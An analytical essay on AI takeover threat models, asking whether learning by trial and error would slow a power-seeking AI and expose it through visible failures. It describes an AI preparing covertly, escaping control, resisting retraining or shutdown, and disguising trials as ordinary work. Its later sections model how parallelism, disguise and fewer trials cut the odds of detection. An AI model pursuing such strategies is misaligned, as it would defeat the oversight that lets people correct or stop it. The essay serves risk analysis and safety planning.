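# Learning by doing as a time cost and detection risk for an AI seeking power

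## What learning by doing is, and why it matters for AI takeover

Learning by doing is improvement that comes from carrying out an activity rather than studying it beforehand. Economists took up the idea to explain why factories get better at making the same product over time. It also matters for AI takeover, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes as the risk that an advanced AI is misaligned (it pursues aims its makers did not intend) and able to overpower humanity. An AI that could work out a takeover entirely in thought might give no sign of its intentions until it had won, but one that had to learn by trial and error might need months or years, and some of its failures might reveal what it was trying to do.

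### Practical knowledge and how people get it

Practical knowledge is knowing how to make something work in a particular setting, and much of it never gets written down. Philosophers distinguish this "knowing how" from "knowing that" something is the case. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, a learner watches a swimmer while an instructor says, truthfully, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The learner now knows a fact about how to swim but might still be unable to do it.

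Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something is a kind of factual knowledge. Gilbert Ryle, who started the modern debate in 1949, argued that it is not. Many who think it is say that the learner must also grasp the facts in a practical way. On one such account, by Pavese, this means breaking a task down into operations the learner can already perform. If so, how much a learner gets from instruction depends on what they can already do. The same would hold for an AI, which might need little practice at a task made up of steps it had mastered and a lot at other tasks.

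Kenneth Arrow brought the term "learning by doing" into economics in 1962. He was struck by an earlier finding about aircraft production, the origin of Wright's law, that unit cost tends to fall by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative output. But according to Geanakoplos's *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, Arrow concluded that people learn from experience by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. Jovanovic (1995) distinguishes invention, which comes from research and development, from improvement, which comes from experience. Improvement on any single process probably has a ceiling, but in some activities it has raised productivity by several hundred percent. Jovanovic also describes learning by doing as a joint product with output, which means that a factory gets the learning by making the goods. This makes the learning harder to keep secret,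 because other people can see the goods or the wreckage from failed attempts.

The alternative is what Gary Pisano calls learning before doing, which means solving problems by theory, simulation or laboratory work before the real activity starts. His *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning* (1994) compared 23 projects to develop drug manufacturing processes. More laboratory work was associated with faster development in traditional chemistry, where the underlying science was deep, but did not seem to help in biotechnology, which was then more of an art. How much one can learn in advance therefore depends on the field as well as on the learner. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995), a study of new machines in factories, treats learning by doing as the default. Designers can spend money on anticipating faults, as the builders of nuclear power plants do, and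 any faults they miss will appear in use.

### The trial-and-error cycle

Product developers learn from trials in a cycle of four steps, and so does anyone who bakes bread in an unfamiliar oven.

1. Conceive a solution. The baker decides that a hotter oven will give a better crust.
2. Build it. The baker makes the dough and turns up the dial.
3. Run it. The loaf bakes for forty minutes.
4. Analyse the error. The crust is good but the base is black, so the baker concludes that this oven heats from below, and next time uses a higher shelf.

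"Error" here means the part of the result that the experimenter did not predict. A loaf that comes out exactly as expected confirms the baker's beliefs but adds little to them, so someone who predicts well needs to bake fewer loaves.

A trial is one attempt in the real world whose result teaches something. Faster thinking shortens the time needed to design a trial and analyse its result. It does much less to shorten building and running the trial, because thinking faster doesn't speed up physical processes such as dough rising. The time cost of trials is the calendar time they take that faster thinking alone cannot remove. Outsiders also get most of their chances to see something while a trial is being built and run. Detection risk is the chance that somebody notices at least one trial or failure and recognises it for what it is. A good simulation reduces both the time cost and the detection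 risk by replacing some of the real runs. Practising in secret is also difficult because the most instructive trials are the ones with surprising results, and it is hard to plan how to hide a result that nobody expected.

### The fast takeover scenario

Fast takeover scenarios usually begin with an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of advances fit into months or less. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how software alone could drive one. AI systems do research that yields better AI systems, which developers put to work on the next round almost immediately. Extrapolating from historical estimates of how much progress research effort produces, they calculate that full automation could make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck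 emerged. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) outlines the takeover itself, which *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises in four phases. First, researchers build a "seed" AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement. Next, it prepares covertly, pretending to be nice and escaping from human control if necessary. Finally, it carries out its plan openly.

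The outline includes a preparation phase but does not explicitly include practice. Chan and colleagues give reasons to think that some practice might be necessary. Software research suits fast learning because an AI agent can change a program and see the result quickly. Progress in a field such as biology might have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. They add that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technological progress very much, because experiments and supply chains for specialised materials take time.

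The practice need not look like preparation for a takeover, though. In *Without specific countermeasures*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines a model called Alex that acquires its general abilities in a laboratory before many copies of it start doing science and engineering in the world. Cotra offers this as a simplification. In her main forecast, advanced systems have already been deployed for years, and most of their further training is "learning from doing". Such a system would practise openly and with permission. It could learn how laboratories, companies and supply chains work by working in them, and to its employers this would look like ordinary work.

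### Decisive strategic advantage and the first critical try

A decisive strategic advantage, a term that goes back to Bostrom, is a position from which an AI could disempower humanity if it tried. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the notion is relative, because a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough today. The level of capability an AI needs can therefore change while it is still learning, and it rises if defences improve faster than the AI does.

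Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, uses the idea to examine a worry of Eliezer Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky holds that people must get alignment, the task of giving AI systems the intended aims, right on the "first critical try", because a failure with a dangerous enough system kills everyone and leaves nobody to try again. Carlsmith places that first critical try at the point when AIs first have a decisive strategic advantage. From then on, human survival depends on what the AIs choose to do, whereas earlier it could rest on what they were unable to do. He distinguishes four forms of the advantage:

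- Unilateral: a single AI agent could take over without the cooperation of any other.
- Coordination: a set of AI agents could take over together, and they are able to coordinate.
- Short-term correlation: humans would lose power if a set of agents all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating.
- Long-term correlation: the same, over a long period.

The form affects how much time people have. Carlsmith imagines two AI agents that escape and spread in different countries, without contact with each other. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have regained full control from the first agent before the second gets going. They have far less chance of doing so if the gap is only a few days. Carlsmith also notes that there may be no single moment at which an AI gains the advantage. Any attempt has some probability of success, and successive systems could each be more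 likely to succeed than the last. If some of the earlier ones tried anyway, people might see attempts fail before they saw one succeed.

Carlsmith argues that people can still learn a good deal before the critical point, both from failures that fall short of catastrophe and from catching AIs that try to take over. He notes that people sometimes get complex technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing, which engineers prepared for by working in similar settings with lower stakes. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a failure during that preparation, the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in a launch simulation in January 1967. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, and six of the seven later missions sent to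 land on the moon succeeded.

An AI planning a takeover has much the same problem. If its first open attempt fails, people may shut it down, so it too has reason to learn where the stakes are lower. According to Carlsmith, the main worry about first critical tries is that people may not learn enough from lower-stakes settings about the critical one. Similarly, an AI needs little dangerous practice if simulations and ordinary work closely resemble the takeover, but if they leave out something important, its first attempt is likely to go wrong in ways it did not foresee.

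### The argument in five steps

A warning shot is a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that alerts people to a larger danger. Among the possible examples in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) are an autonomous AI that slowly accrues resources and an AI that attempts some misaligned action and fails. The intervention window is the time between recognition of a threat and the point after which nobody can stop it. With these terms, the argument that practice would slow an AI down and give it away has five steps:

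1. The plan needs knowledge that only real trials give.
2. The trials take calendar time that intelligence cannot remove.
3. Some trials fail visibly.
4. Observers recognise what the failures mean.
5. They act effectively before the intervention window closes.

The time cost depends on how many trials the AI needs and how long it must wait for their results. Both vary with its plan. An AI that could take over using skills it already had, such as hacking, would need few new trials, but one that had to build and run unfamiliar factories might need very many.

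Writers on AI risk disagree about whether AIs will fail visibly before one is able to take over. *Will there be warning shots?* says that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes, and that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." Others expect visible failures from weaker systems. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI abilities are uneven, so a model that is excellent in one domain and poor in another might overestimate itself or misunderstand a key constraint, and fail where people can see. A contributor to *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, expects AI employees to embezzle funds and AI assistants to threaten their users, often enough that most people will see a serious problem. Both views could be right about the systems they describe. It is unclear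 how long the world will contain AIs that are capable enough to try something alarming but not yet capable enough to get away with it.

Seeing a failure is easier than understanding it. The essayist Gwern argues that an early warning shot will by definition look amateurish, perhaps even adorable, like a small child coldly threatening to kill an adult. People may also fail to connect the harm with AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), a LessWrong post that argues against waiting for such events, gives the example of a pandemic that somebody starts with an AI's help. The pathogen might carry no trace of that help, and researchers still haven't settled where COVID-19 came from, or even where the 1918 influenza began. If change is gradual, people may get used to each small step and never become alarmed.

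Alarm does not guarantee action either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models AI development as a race in which coming second is worth almost nothing. In the model, a warning shot therefore hardly changes the pressure to deploy first, even though it raises the players' estimate of how bad a disaster would be. A player speeds up if it rates its own odds above its rival's. This result depends on the assumed payoffs, which the paper says governments could change after a severe enough shock, for instance through new liability rules.

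A developer's response to a warning can even make later warnings less likely. In Cotra's story, the developer might catch Alex trying to seize control and react in the obvious way, by giving it a large negative reward in training. Cotra expects this would push Alex to be more patient and calculating, making further warning signs harder for researchers to see. The developer would have done the fourth step of the trial cycle for the AI and told it where its attempt went wrong.

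Because the steps are separate, learning by doing can delay an AI even when the warning fails. An AI might need two years of trials to learn how to run a chip factory, and carry out all of them as part of a job its owners gave it. Engineers might see dozens of its failures and repair each as an ordinary fault. A government might understand the danger but hesitate because a rival state would carry on. A warning can also come without much delay to the AI, if a weak system fails conspicuously in its first week. Slow learning has some value even when nobody notices it, since defences may improve in the meantime, though not in response to that particular AI.

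## The argument that an AI would need trial and error, and the replies

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made an early version of the argument in 2008. In *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, he used the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone. He was writing about the Singularity, in which an intelligence explosion quickly leads to solutions to most technical problems. In one scenario he quotes, an AI absorbs the internet's unused computing power within hours, works out how to design artificial proteins a few hours later, orders some from a dozen laboratories, and has a working nanomachine soon after the parcels arrive.

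### The case for trial and error

Kelly accepts that machines could become smarter than people and would speed up science. But he considers thinking only a part of science, perhaps a small one. Without experiments, prototypes and failures, he writes, an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results". Nobody could work out how cells age by reading every published paper, because scientists have not yet collected enough of the right data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles. Experiments on living things also take what Kelly calls calendar time, since a cell's metabolism runs at its own pace. A simulated cell could run faster, but researchers would have to check it against real ones.

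Kelly's essay is relevant to the first two steps of the argument, that some knowledge comes only from trials and that trials take time. He did not discuss takeover or the chance that failures would expose an AI.

*Contra EY* (2022), a LessWrong post responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky (EY), applied similar reasoning to AI takeover. Yudkowsky had just sketched one way a powerful AI might kill everyone. In his scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order and persuades somebody to mix the results. The mixture forms a microscopic factory, which builds lethal machines that copy themselves. The post points out Yudkowsky's unstated assumption that all of this would work without the failed attempts that human inventors go through.

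The post concedes that engineers can be very fast. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna produced its first batch of COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But both teams had decades of earlier work to build on. An AI making nanotechnology out of proteins would be more like the Wright brothers, who had no working aeroplane to copy. The post therefore looks at technologies whose developers had little earlier work to draw on.

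| Technology | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | The Wright brothers begin work | First mass-manufactured aeroplane | 27 |
| Submarine | *Nautilus*, a proof of concept (1800) | *Hunley*, able to sink a warship (1863) | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's paper on relativity | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | First synthesis (1984) | First mass manufacture | 36 |

The post estimates from these and similar cases that an AI, however intelligent, would need at least 30 years before it could rely on robots instead of people.

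One reader objected that some 200,000 aeroplanes served in the First World War, long before the post dates their mass manufacture. Others asked how much of the time inventors had spent on the problem, since nobody worked steadily on submarines for 63 years. These objections make the figure much less reliable. The Wrights needed only four of the 27 years to build a successful prototype, and most of the rest went into turning it into an industry. An AI might therefore face a delay of something like four years if it needed one working device, or something like 27 if it needed an industry.

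*Contra EY* argues that most AIs would need human industry. Even a pencil depends on loggers, railways, graphite miners and rubber growers, and tens of millions of people keep such supply chains going. An AI that killed them before replacing them would lose its own supply of electricity and chips. Hacking a factory would not be enough either. The post quotes a commenter called anonymousaisafety, who explains that even highly automated plants make a fixed set of products, need physical adjustment to make anything else, and rely on people to load materials and move half-finished goods. Making a computer chip from raw material takes roughly 14 to 24 weeks. An AI might cut that to ten weeks or even one, but it would first have to design new machines and have somebody install them.

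This part of the case is stronger than the historical analogy because it rests on how factories work now. Large weapons programmes have similar delays. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years to go from initial design to production at scale. A weapon meant to kill nearly everyone would also have to work the first time, so even an AI with no interest in safety would have reason to test it.

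### Whether thought and simulation could replace trials

*Think Twice* (2013), a blog post written in answer to Kelly, asks how much information a reasoner needs to reach a given conclusion, and suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to find out. People have often missed conclusions they had enough information to reach. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded one flew in 1783. People can also recognise things from very little information. In one study, half of the respondents recognised Napoleon in a portrait six pixels by seven, which takes about 168 bits to store.

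People could recognise Napoleon from a tiny portrait because they had seen pictures of him before, so the example is weak evidence about how much anyone could infer about a machine that nobody has built. The balloon is better evidence. Its inventors needed an idea more than new measurements, and a cleverer society might have had that idea much earlier, though somebody would still have had to build a balloon and see whether it flew.

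A more direct reply is that simulation could replace trial and error. A commenter on *Contra EY* argued that physicists already know the laws that matter for anything an AI would need in a takeover. In the commenter's view, people run experiments because their software is too crude and their computers are too slow, and an AI with huge computing power might fix both problems.

anonymousaisafety replies that accurate simulation takes a lot of computing time. A real circuit or weather system changes continuously, while a simulation advances in small time steps, and shorter steps make it more accurate but slower. Electronics engineers therefore use rough simulations for everyday work and save the detailed ones, which can run for days, for the most critical parts. The rest of the board might therefore fail when it is built. AI can ease this tradeoff between speed and accuracy but not remove it.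 Nvidia used an AI system that was 94% accurate to cut one calculation from three hours to three seconds, but an engineer would still want the slow version before paying for manufacture. Many planning and design problems are worse, because the computing time of every known exact method rises extremely fast as the problem grows.

Other commenters replied that an AI would only have to solve the problems in its plan, and that it could choose a plan made of easy ones. Suppose the energy needed to break a chemical bond varies by 5% in ways that are too complicated to calculate. The AI could design its machine to apply 10% more than the average and skip the calculation. It could also use the experiments that chemists have already published. The sceptics answered that an easy approach can be hard to find. Chemists looking for better catalysts for fixing nitrogen, or for superconductors that work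 at room temperature, still have to try things in the laboratory. A participant who simulates materials professionally took a middle position, saying that exact quantum calculations are impossibly slow but that approximations work quite well for different purposes.

The sceptics are right that an AI could not simulate the world perfectly, but it would not necessarily need many trials. An engineer with an imperfect model can leave a margin for error and keep to conditions where the model is accurate enough. This reply succeeds for designs close to things people have already built and measured. It is much weaker for self-assembling nanotechnology, where there is almost nothing to check a model against.

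AlphaFold 2, which in 2020 predicted protein shapes far better than any earlier system, illustrates both points. Yudkowsky cites it as a rebuke to people who had doubted that even a superintelligence could solve the protein folding problem. AlphaFold spares biologists many measurements, but it learned from protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out in laboratories. An AI can use the results of trials that people have already carried out and recorded.

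A different reply is based on the fact that most failures look avoidable afterwards. One commenter said that a smarter engineer could nearly always have foreseen a software failure, from a failed test to a company-wide outage. Another answered that people still cannot build large software systems without a lot of trial and error. A third suggested that in physical engineering, the explanation for a failure may come decades later and from a physicist.

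Hindsight makes this reply look stronger than it is. An engineer learns which of a thousand possible faults mattered only after a failure, and checking them all beforehand may take more work than running the trial. A much better reasoner would check more of them and would probably fail less often, but that is no reason to expect zero failures from a system made of many new parts that affect one another.

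The simplest way for an AI to avoid the need for trials is to use only existing technology. A commenter gave hacking as an example, saying that people are already good at it and that an AI could use it to send false orders to troops and disrupt supplies. Someone objected that the most important American military systems are not connected to the ordinary internet. *Contra EY* had considered plans of this kind for an AI that did not mind dying along with humanity, such as tricking one country into a nuclear strike on another. It dismissed them because either people could already carry them out without AI or they would take decades to develop. Another commenter pointed out that the first reason is not reassuring, because the main thing stopping people may be that hardly anyone wants to carry out such a plan.

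The reply that an AI could use existing technology therefore weakens the first step of the argument the most. It is strongest for an AI that is indifferent to its own survival, because an AI that wanted to outlive the attack would still depend on the supply chain.

### Whether an AI could run its trials faster

*Think Twice* accepts that some physical experiments are unavoidable, but says an AI could finish them sooner by running each one faster, using less material, running many at once, and choosing the most informative ones. Laboratories already do some of this. In one automated drug-testing system, a robot applies 1,536 compounds to 1,536 samples in a single cycle, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. The post describes hypothetical warehouses full of such machines. It also points to the Second World War, when governments that spent heavily on research got radar, jet aircraft, ballistic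 missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years, although work on some had begun before the war.

How much time an AI saves by running experiments in parallel depends on whether one experiment has to wait for the result of another. If a chemist wants to know which of 1,536 compounds kills a bacterium, a robot can test them all in the time it takes to test one. If she then has to alter the best compound and test it again, the second round cannot start until the first has finished. Running tests in parallel reduces the number of rounds but does not make the bacteria grow faster. Choosing better experiments also reduces the number of rounds, and intelligence probably helps most here. Miniature equipment can shorten each round in some kinds of physics and chemistry, but not in a study of a drug's effects on the human body over a year.

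Given these replies, the time cost should be much smaller, though not zero. Kelly might agree, since he expected AI to accelerate discovery and denied only that the results would be instant. His "years, or months, or at least days" allows for a takeover that is slower than the Singularity is supposed to be but still fast compared with how quickly governments act.

*Contra EY* also argues that progress would be slow because research gets harder. It cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues that keeping up the growth in the number of components on a chip took about 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. This is weak support for a time cost, because the finding is about how much effort progress takes, and an AI that could copy itself thousands of times could supply plenty of it.

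One commenter agreed that an AI would need lots of trial and error to develop a major new technology, but expected it to be much faster than human researchers if people cooperated with it. The commenter also thought that secrecy might be a big constraint. A hidden AI could use only the equipment it could rent or hijack without attracting attention. With human help it could use whole laboratories, but it would have to work in front of the people helping it.

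### Whether anyone would notice

That trade-off would protect people if working in the open meant revealing the plan. A commenter on *Contra EY* doubted this, suggesting that a smart enough system could think of innocent-seeming experiments that gave it the data it wanted, preferably ones that also greatly benefited humanity. Someone else imagined the ideal experiment as one that takes five unnoticed seconds on a hacked internet-connected toilet.

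An AI could practise persuasion in much the same way. According to another comment, once it was outside its developer's control it could send phishing emails, use dating apps and run a channel of fake cat videos, and lose almost nothing when any of these failed. People would see the failures, but most phishing emails fail anyway, and the people who delete them do not ask who sent them.

These replies concern the third and fourth steps of the argument, that trials fail visibly and that observers understand what the failures mean. They work well when an AI needs the same knowledge for a takeover as for a legitimate job, as with much of protein chemistry. They are weaker when the AI has to learn about the harmful act itself. It is hard to think of a useful product whose development involves testing whether a disease kills vaccinated people, or whether a program can survive its owners' attempts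 to switch it off. Even then, somebody might order the work as defensive research.

*Contra EY* more or less concedes the point about detection. In its forecast, people build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's, around 2040. A few years of peaceful coexistence follow, in which people mock the researchers who had warned of danger. The AI then spends decades persuading humanity to let it run the world's supply chains and carry out complex experiments, supposedly to raise living standards. When everything is ready, it kills everyone. The trials take place in full view for 30 years without producing a warning that anybody acts on. The post argues that the need for trials would delay the AI, and any safety would have to come from what people did with the extra time. The hope is that they would manage the AI's dealings with the physical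 world more carefully.

### Learning inside real organisations

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, makes a version of the argument that depends less on exotic technology. He writes in his 2025 slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." He and Sayash Kapoor made the wider case in an essay with the same title, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that developers improve a technology by watching what happens when people use it, so each round of improvement has to wait for the last one to spread.

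Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, explains the idea by comparing two AI systems. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after three hours of playing against itself. Work on Waymo's self-driving cars goes back some 20 years, because the company tests every stage on real roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most valuable work to be more like driving than like chess. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and a system that does well in its developer's tests can do badly outside them. They cite a sepsis prediction tool that missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

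In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan debated how far this argument holds. Cotra summarised it as two delays: developers have to wait for data from real use, and people may not want to be test subjects for a system that still has faults. Narayanan broadly agreed. He said that AI systems can learn to handle unusual cases, but that they will often have to do so within real organisations doing real tasks. He added that the harm done by mistakes also matters. An AI that writes research reports is more useful than one that shops, partly because a bad report does less harm than a bad purchase.

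Cotra replied that an AI might transfer what it learned in one setting to another. Companies might train it on games, programming, simulations and their own internal work, where data is plentiful. In her illustration, ten million attempts at video games cut the number of real-world examples the AI needs to become a lawyer or an engineer from ten million to ten thousand. The AI might also lack only one or two general skills, such as noticing its own errors and learning from few examples. If it learned those in training, it would not need long practice in each occupation.

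Transfer of this kind would considerably weaken the first step of the argument, since ten thousand trials take far less time than ten million and give people fewer chances to notice something odd. Narayanan accepted that it would count against him. He said it would be convincing if somebody developed an AI's real-world skill almost entirely in a laboratory, such as driving, planning a wedding, or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. It would also be a big shift if a general assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026 that anyone could immediately use to send emails and book flights. He deserves credit for naming these tests in advance, but neither debater could say how to measure transfer well when outsiders do not know what a company has trained its AI on.

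Narayanan and Cotra disagreed more about how much warning people would get. Narayanan expects AI to affect the world gradually whatever happens inside AI companies, and thinks that if people get no early warning, the most likely reason will be that they were not measuring the right things. Cotra worries that companies will use their systems mainly for AI research, so that very capable AI reaches everyone else suddenly. She also distinguished between AI replacing the last worker and the first disastrous use of AI, which matters a great deal for takeover. Replacing the last worker takes a long time because cautious industries such as medicine and law slow it down. A disastrous use could come sooner, because regulation and customers' preferences will not restrain someone who ignores both.

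Narayanan's speed limit is therefore more informative about the economy than about takeover. An AI planning to seize power doesn't need to satisfy customers in every hospital, but it does need to be reliable at whatever its plan involves. If it can learn to be reliable only through real work, the limit applies to it too. Cotra said she would like AI to need billions of examples for each job, because harms would then appear first in smaller forms and people would get many chances to deal with them.

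### Practise or gamble

Some sceptics of fast takeover have used Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try against him, arguing that the AI gets only one try too. It can either practise and risk detection or gamble on an untested plan.

In an invented example, an AI has a 20% chance of success if it acts now and an 80% chance if it finishes practising first, but there is a 50% risk that people catch it practising and shut it down. Practising gives it a 40% chance overall (0.5 × 0.8), so practising first is better. If there is also a 60% chance that its developer retrains or replaces it before it finishes, practising gives it only a 16% chance (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8), and acting immediately is slightly better. Close monitoring and frequent retraining would thus push such an AI towards early attempts, which in this example would fail 80% of the time.

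A commenter on *Contra EY* described an AI in roughly this position that, faced with shutdown or retraining, would rather wreck the supply chain and probably fail at its goals than submit and certainly fail. Someone replied that an AI which cannot yet maintain its own data centres would be destroying itself, and might prefer to accept some changes to its goals and achieve part of what it wanted. Either could happen, depending on what the AI values. The gamble is also harder for an AI that cannot tell whether its situation is real, because its developer may have staged the opportunity as a test.

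The symmetry is incomplete in two ways. People who lose control may never get another chance, while an AI that fails can have successors with the same aims. More importantly, an AI has to choose between practising and gambling only if practice is risky. If it can learn what it needs through permitted work, it can improve its chance of success with hardly any risk of exposure. The symmetry argument is therefore strongest for skills with no innocent use.

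Yudkowsky imagined a single attack that nobody detects until it is over. A commenter thought an AI would more likely combine many kinds of attack, none certain to work, and overwhelm people with their number. The plan could then succeed even if some attacks failed. *Contra EY* answered that people would notice the first few and might decide to destroy the world's AI chips, a step that is unimaginable in ordinary times. So a plan that tolerates more failures also gives people more warning, unless the attacks all come at once.

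### What has changed since 2022

Some of the older premises now look weak. *Contra EY* expected AGI around 2040, which now looks late. It pointed out that AlphaFold 2 gave one stable shape for each protein and could not handle protein complexes or the small molecules that bind to proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts many such complexes. The post also said that Boston Dynamics' robots could only follow set routines on prepared courses, which a commenter questioned at the time. The premises about physical processes have held up better. Cells still divide at their own pace, and an AI that designs a better chip still has to wait for a factory to make it.

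The largest change is in work that an AI can do inside a computer. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) said that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research. He still defended the framework of AI as normal technology "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. He took that possibility seriously but said he was not losing much sleep over it.

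By November, the emphasis had moved further from how AI learns and towards how society absorbs it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to continue improving quickly, but argue that the pace of social transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They reject both the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the view that existing institutions should stay as they are. For example, finding a drug may take less and less time while clinical trials still take years, and they ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could make the trials faster.

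Some of the time cost of drug trials comes from rules, because human researchers must wait for ethics committees and licences. An AI that could run trials illegally would avoid those waits, but it would still have to wait for the drug to act.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. This is some evidence for the first step of the argument, since a takeover is an open-ended task that nobody can score quickly and automatically. But the tests measured what the agents could do at the time, not how many real trials they would need to improve, and the group plans to repeat them as models get better. The group also wants a broad set of defences against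 AI's risks rather than relying on slow progress for safety, and it considers society's resilience the most neglected of these defences.

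## A model of trials, time and the chance of being noticed

The more trials an AI runs, the longer its practice takes and the greater the risk that it will be noticed. A small model with illustrative numbers shows how time and risk are related.

If an AI needs n trials, runs m at once, and waits t weeks for each result, it needs about nt/m weeks in all. Suppose each trial also has a chance p of giving the AI away, independently of the others. For example, if outsiders see a fifth of the trials and would recognise a tenth of those for what they are, p is 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02. The chance that all n trials go unnoticed is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gives the AI away is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

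### A worked case

If an AI needs 200 trials of two weeks each, and each trial has a 2% chance of being detected, people have about a 98% chance of detecting at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). On average, the first detection comes at the fiftieth trial (1/0.02). If the AI runs its trials one at a time, that is around week 100 of 400, which leaves people about 300 weeks to respond. Running ten at a time doesn't change the overall chance of detection, because the number of trials is the same, but the first detection then comes around week 10 of 40, which leaves only about 30 weeks.

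| | One trial at a time | Ten at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 400 weeks | 40 weeks |
| Chance of any detection | 98% | 98% |
| Expected first detection | about week 100 | about week 10 |
| Time left after it | about 300 weeks | about 30 weeks |
| Chance of at least 26 weeks' notice | 98% | 76% |
| Chance of at least a year's notice | 97% | none |

The last two rows matter most for the intervention window. An AI running ten trials at a time finishes 70 of them by week 14, the last week that leaves people half a year to act. The chance that someone has noticed it by then is 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or about 76%. If governments need a full year to act, they can't stop this AI even if they catch it in its first week.

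Now suppose the AI disguises its trials better, so that p falls from 0.02 to 0.001. The chance that anyone ever notices drops to about 18%, whatever the speed. Working ten times faster without the better disguise still leaves that chance at 98%, so disguise does more than speed to keep the AI hidden. An AI with both advantages is worse still for people, who would have only about a 7% chance of half a year's notice.

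Needing fewer trials helps as much as disguising them. When p is small, the chance of detection depends almost entirely on n × p, so ten trials at 2% are about as risky as 200 trials at 0.1%.

The most doubtful assumption is that trials are independent. The same people and monitoring software may watch every trial, so whether they can recognise the signs affects all of them. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.04 for every trial or zero for every trial. The average is still 0.02, but the chance of detection over 200 trials falls from 98% to 50%, and further trials hardly raise it. Many failures are therefore a much weaker safeguard if they all look innocent for the same reason. The model also treats all trials as equally useful, although learning curves usually flatten with experience.

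### How intelligence reduces the number of trials

Suppose an AI has 1,000 possible designs for a device, all equally likely to be the one that works. If it tries them one by one, it will need about 500 trials on average. But if each test ruled out half of the remaining designs, ten tests would be enough, since ten halvings reduce 1,000 candidates to one. In general, finding the working design among N equally likely ones takes at least log₂ N pass/fail tests on average. An AI can do better only if it rules out some designs beforehand or gets more than a pass or a fail from each test, for instance by fitting sensors that record how a device broke.

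At two weeks per test and a 2% detection risk, the search by halves takes 20 weeks and has an 18% chance of exposing the AI. The one-by-one search takes about 1,000 weeks on average and has about a 95% chance of exposing it. Intelligence can therefore reduce both the time needed and the risk of detection, even if each test takes just as long.

But halving only works if one test can give information about many designs. If 500 designs have a steel casing and 500 an aluminium one, a test of the casing alone might eliminate half of them. No such test exists if each design fails for a different reason. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999), a working paper on product development, illustrates the difference with an example made famous by the economist Herbert Simon. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who gets no feedback until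 the door opens has to search among 100¹⁰ combinations. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief needs about 50 tries per dial, or 500 altogether.

The same paper explains why it helps if a design consists of separate parts. A door might have three candidate mechanisms for closing it and two for locking it. If an engineer can test the two functions separately, five tests cover every option. If the functions share components, the engineer has to test all six combinations, and the gap widens quickly as the number of parts grows. A takeover plan whose parts work independently would similarly need few trials, and an AI could pass off many of them as ordinary work. If the parts only work in combination, the AI may have to rehearse the whole plan, which would take many more trials and be much harder to disguise.

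### Running trials in parallel

The worked case assumes that an AI running ten trials at once still needs only 200 in total, which is a little generous to the AI. The published version of *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 2001) points out that parallel testing usually takes more tests than sequential testing, because testers can't use the result of one test to choose another that is already running.

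Their working paper derives the cheapest way to split a search among N designs into batches. Let c be the cost of one test and d the cost of the delay caused by one round of testing. If all the designs are equally likely to work, the best number of batches is roughly √(2cN/d), so it is better to use more, smaller batches when tests are expensive relative to delay. For 1,000 designs, with a test that costs a hundredth as much as a round's delay, the formula gives four batches, of 400, 300, 200 and 100 designs. The search then takes two rounds and about 650 tests on average. Testing the designs one by one would take about 500 rounds and 500 tests.

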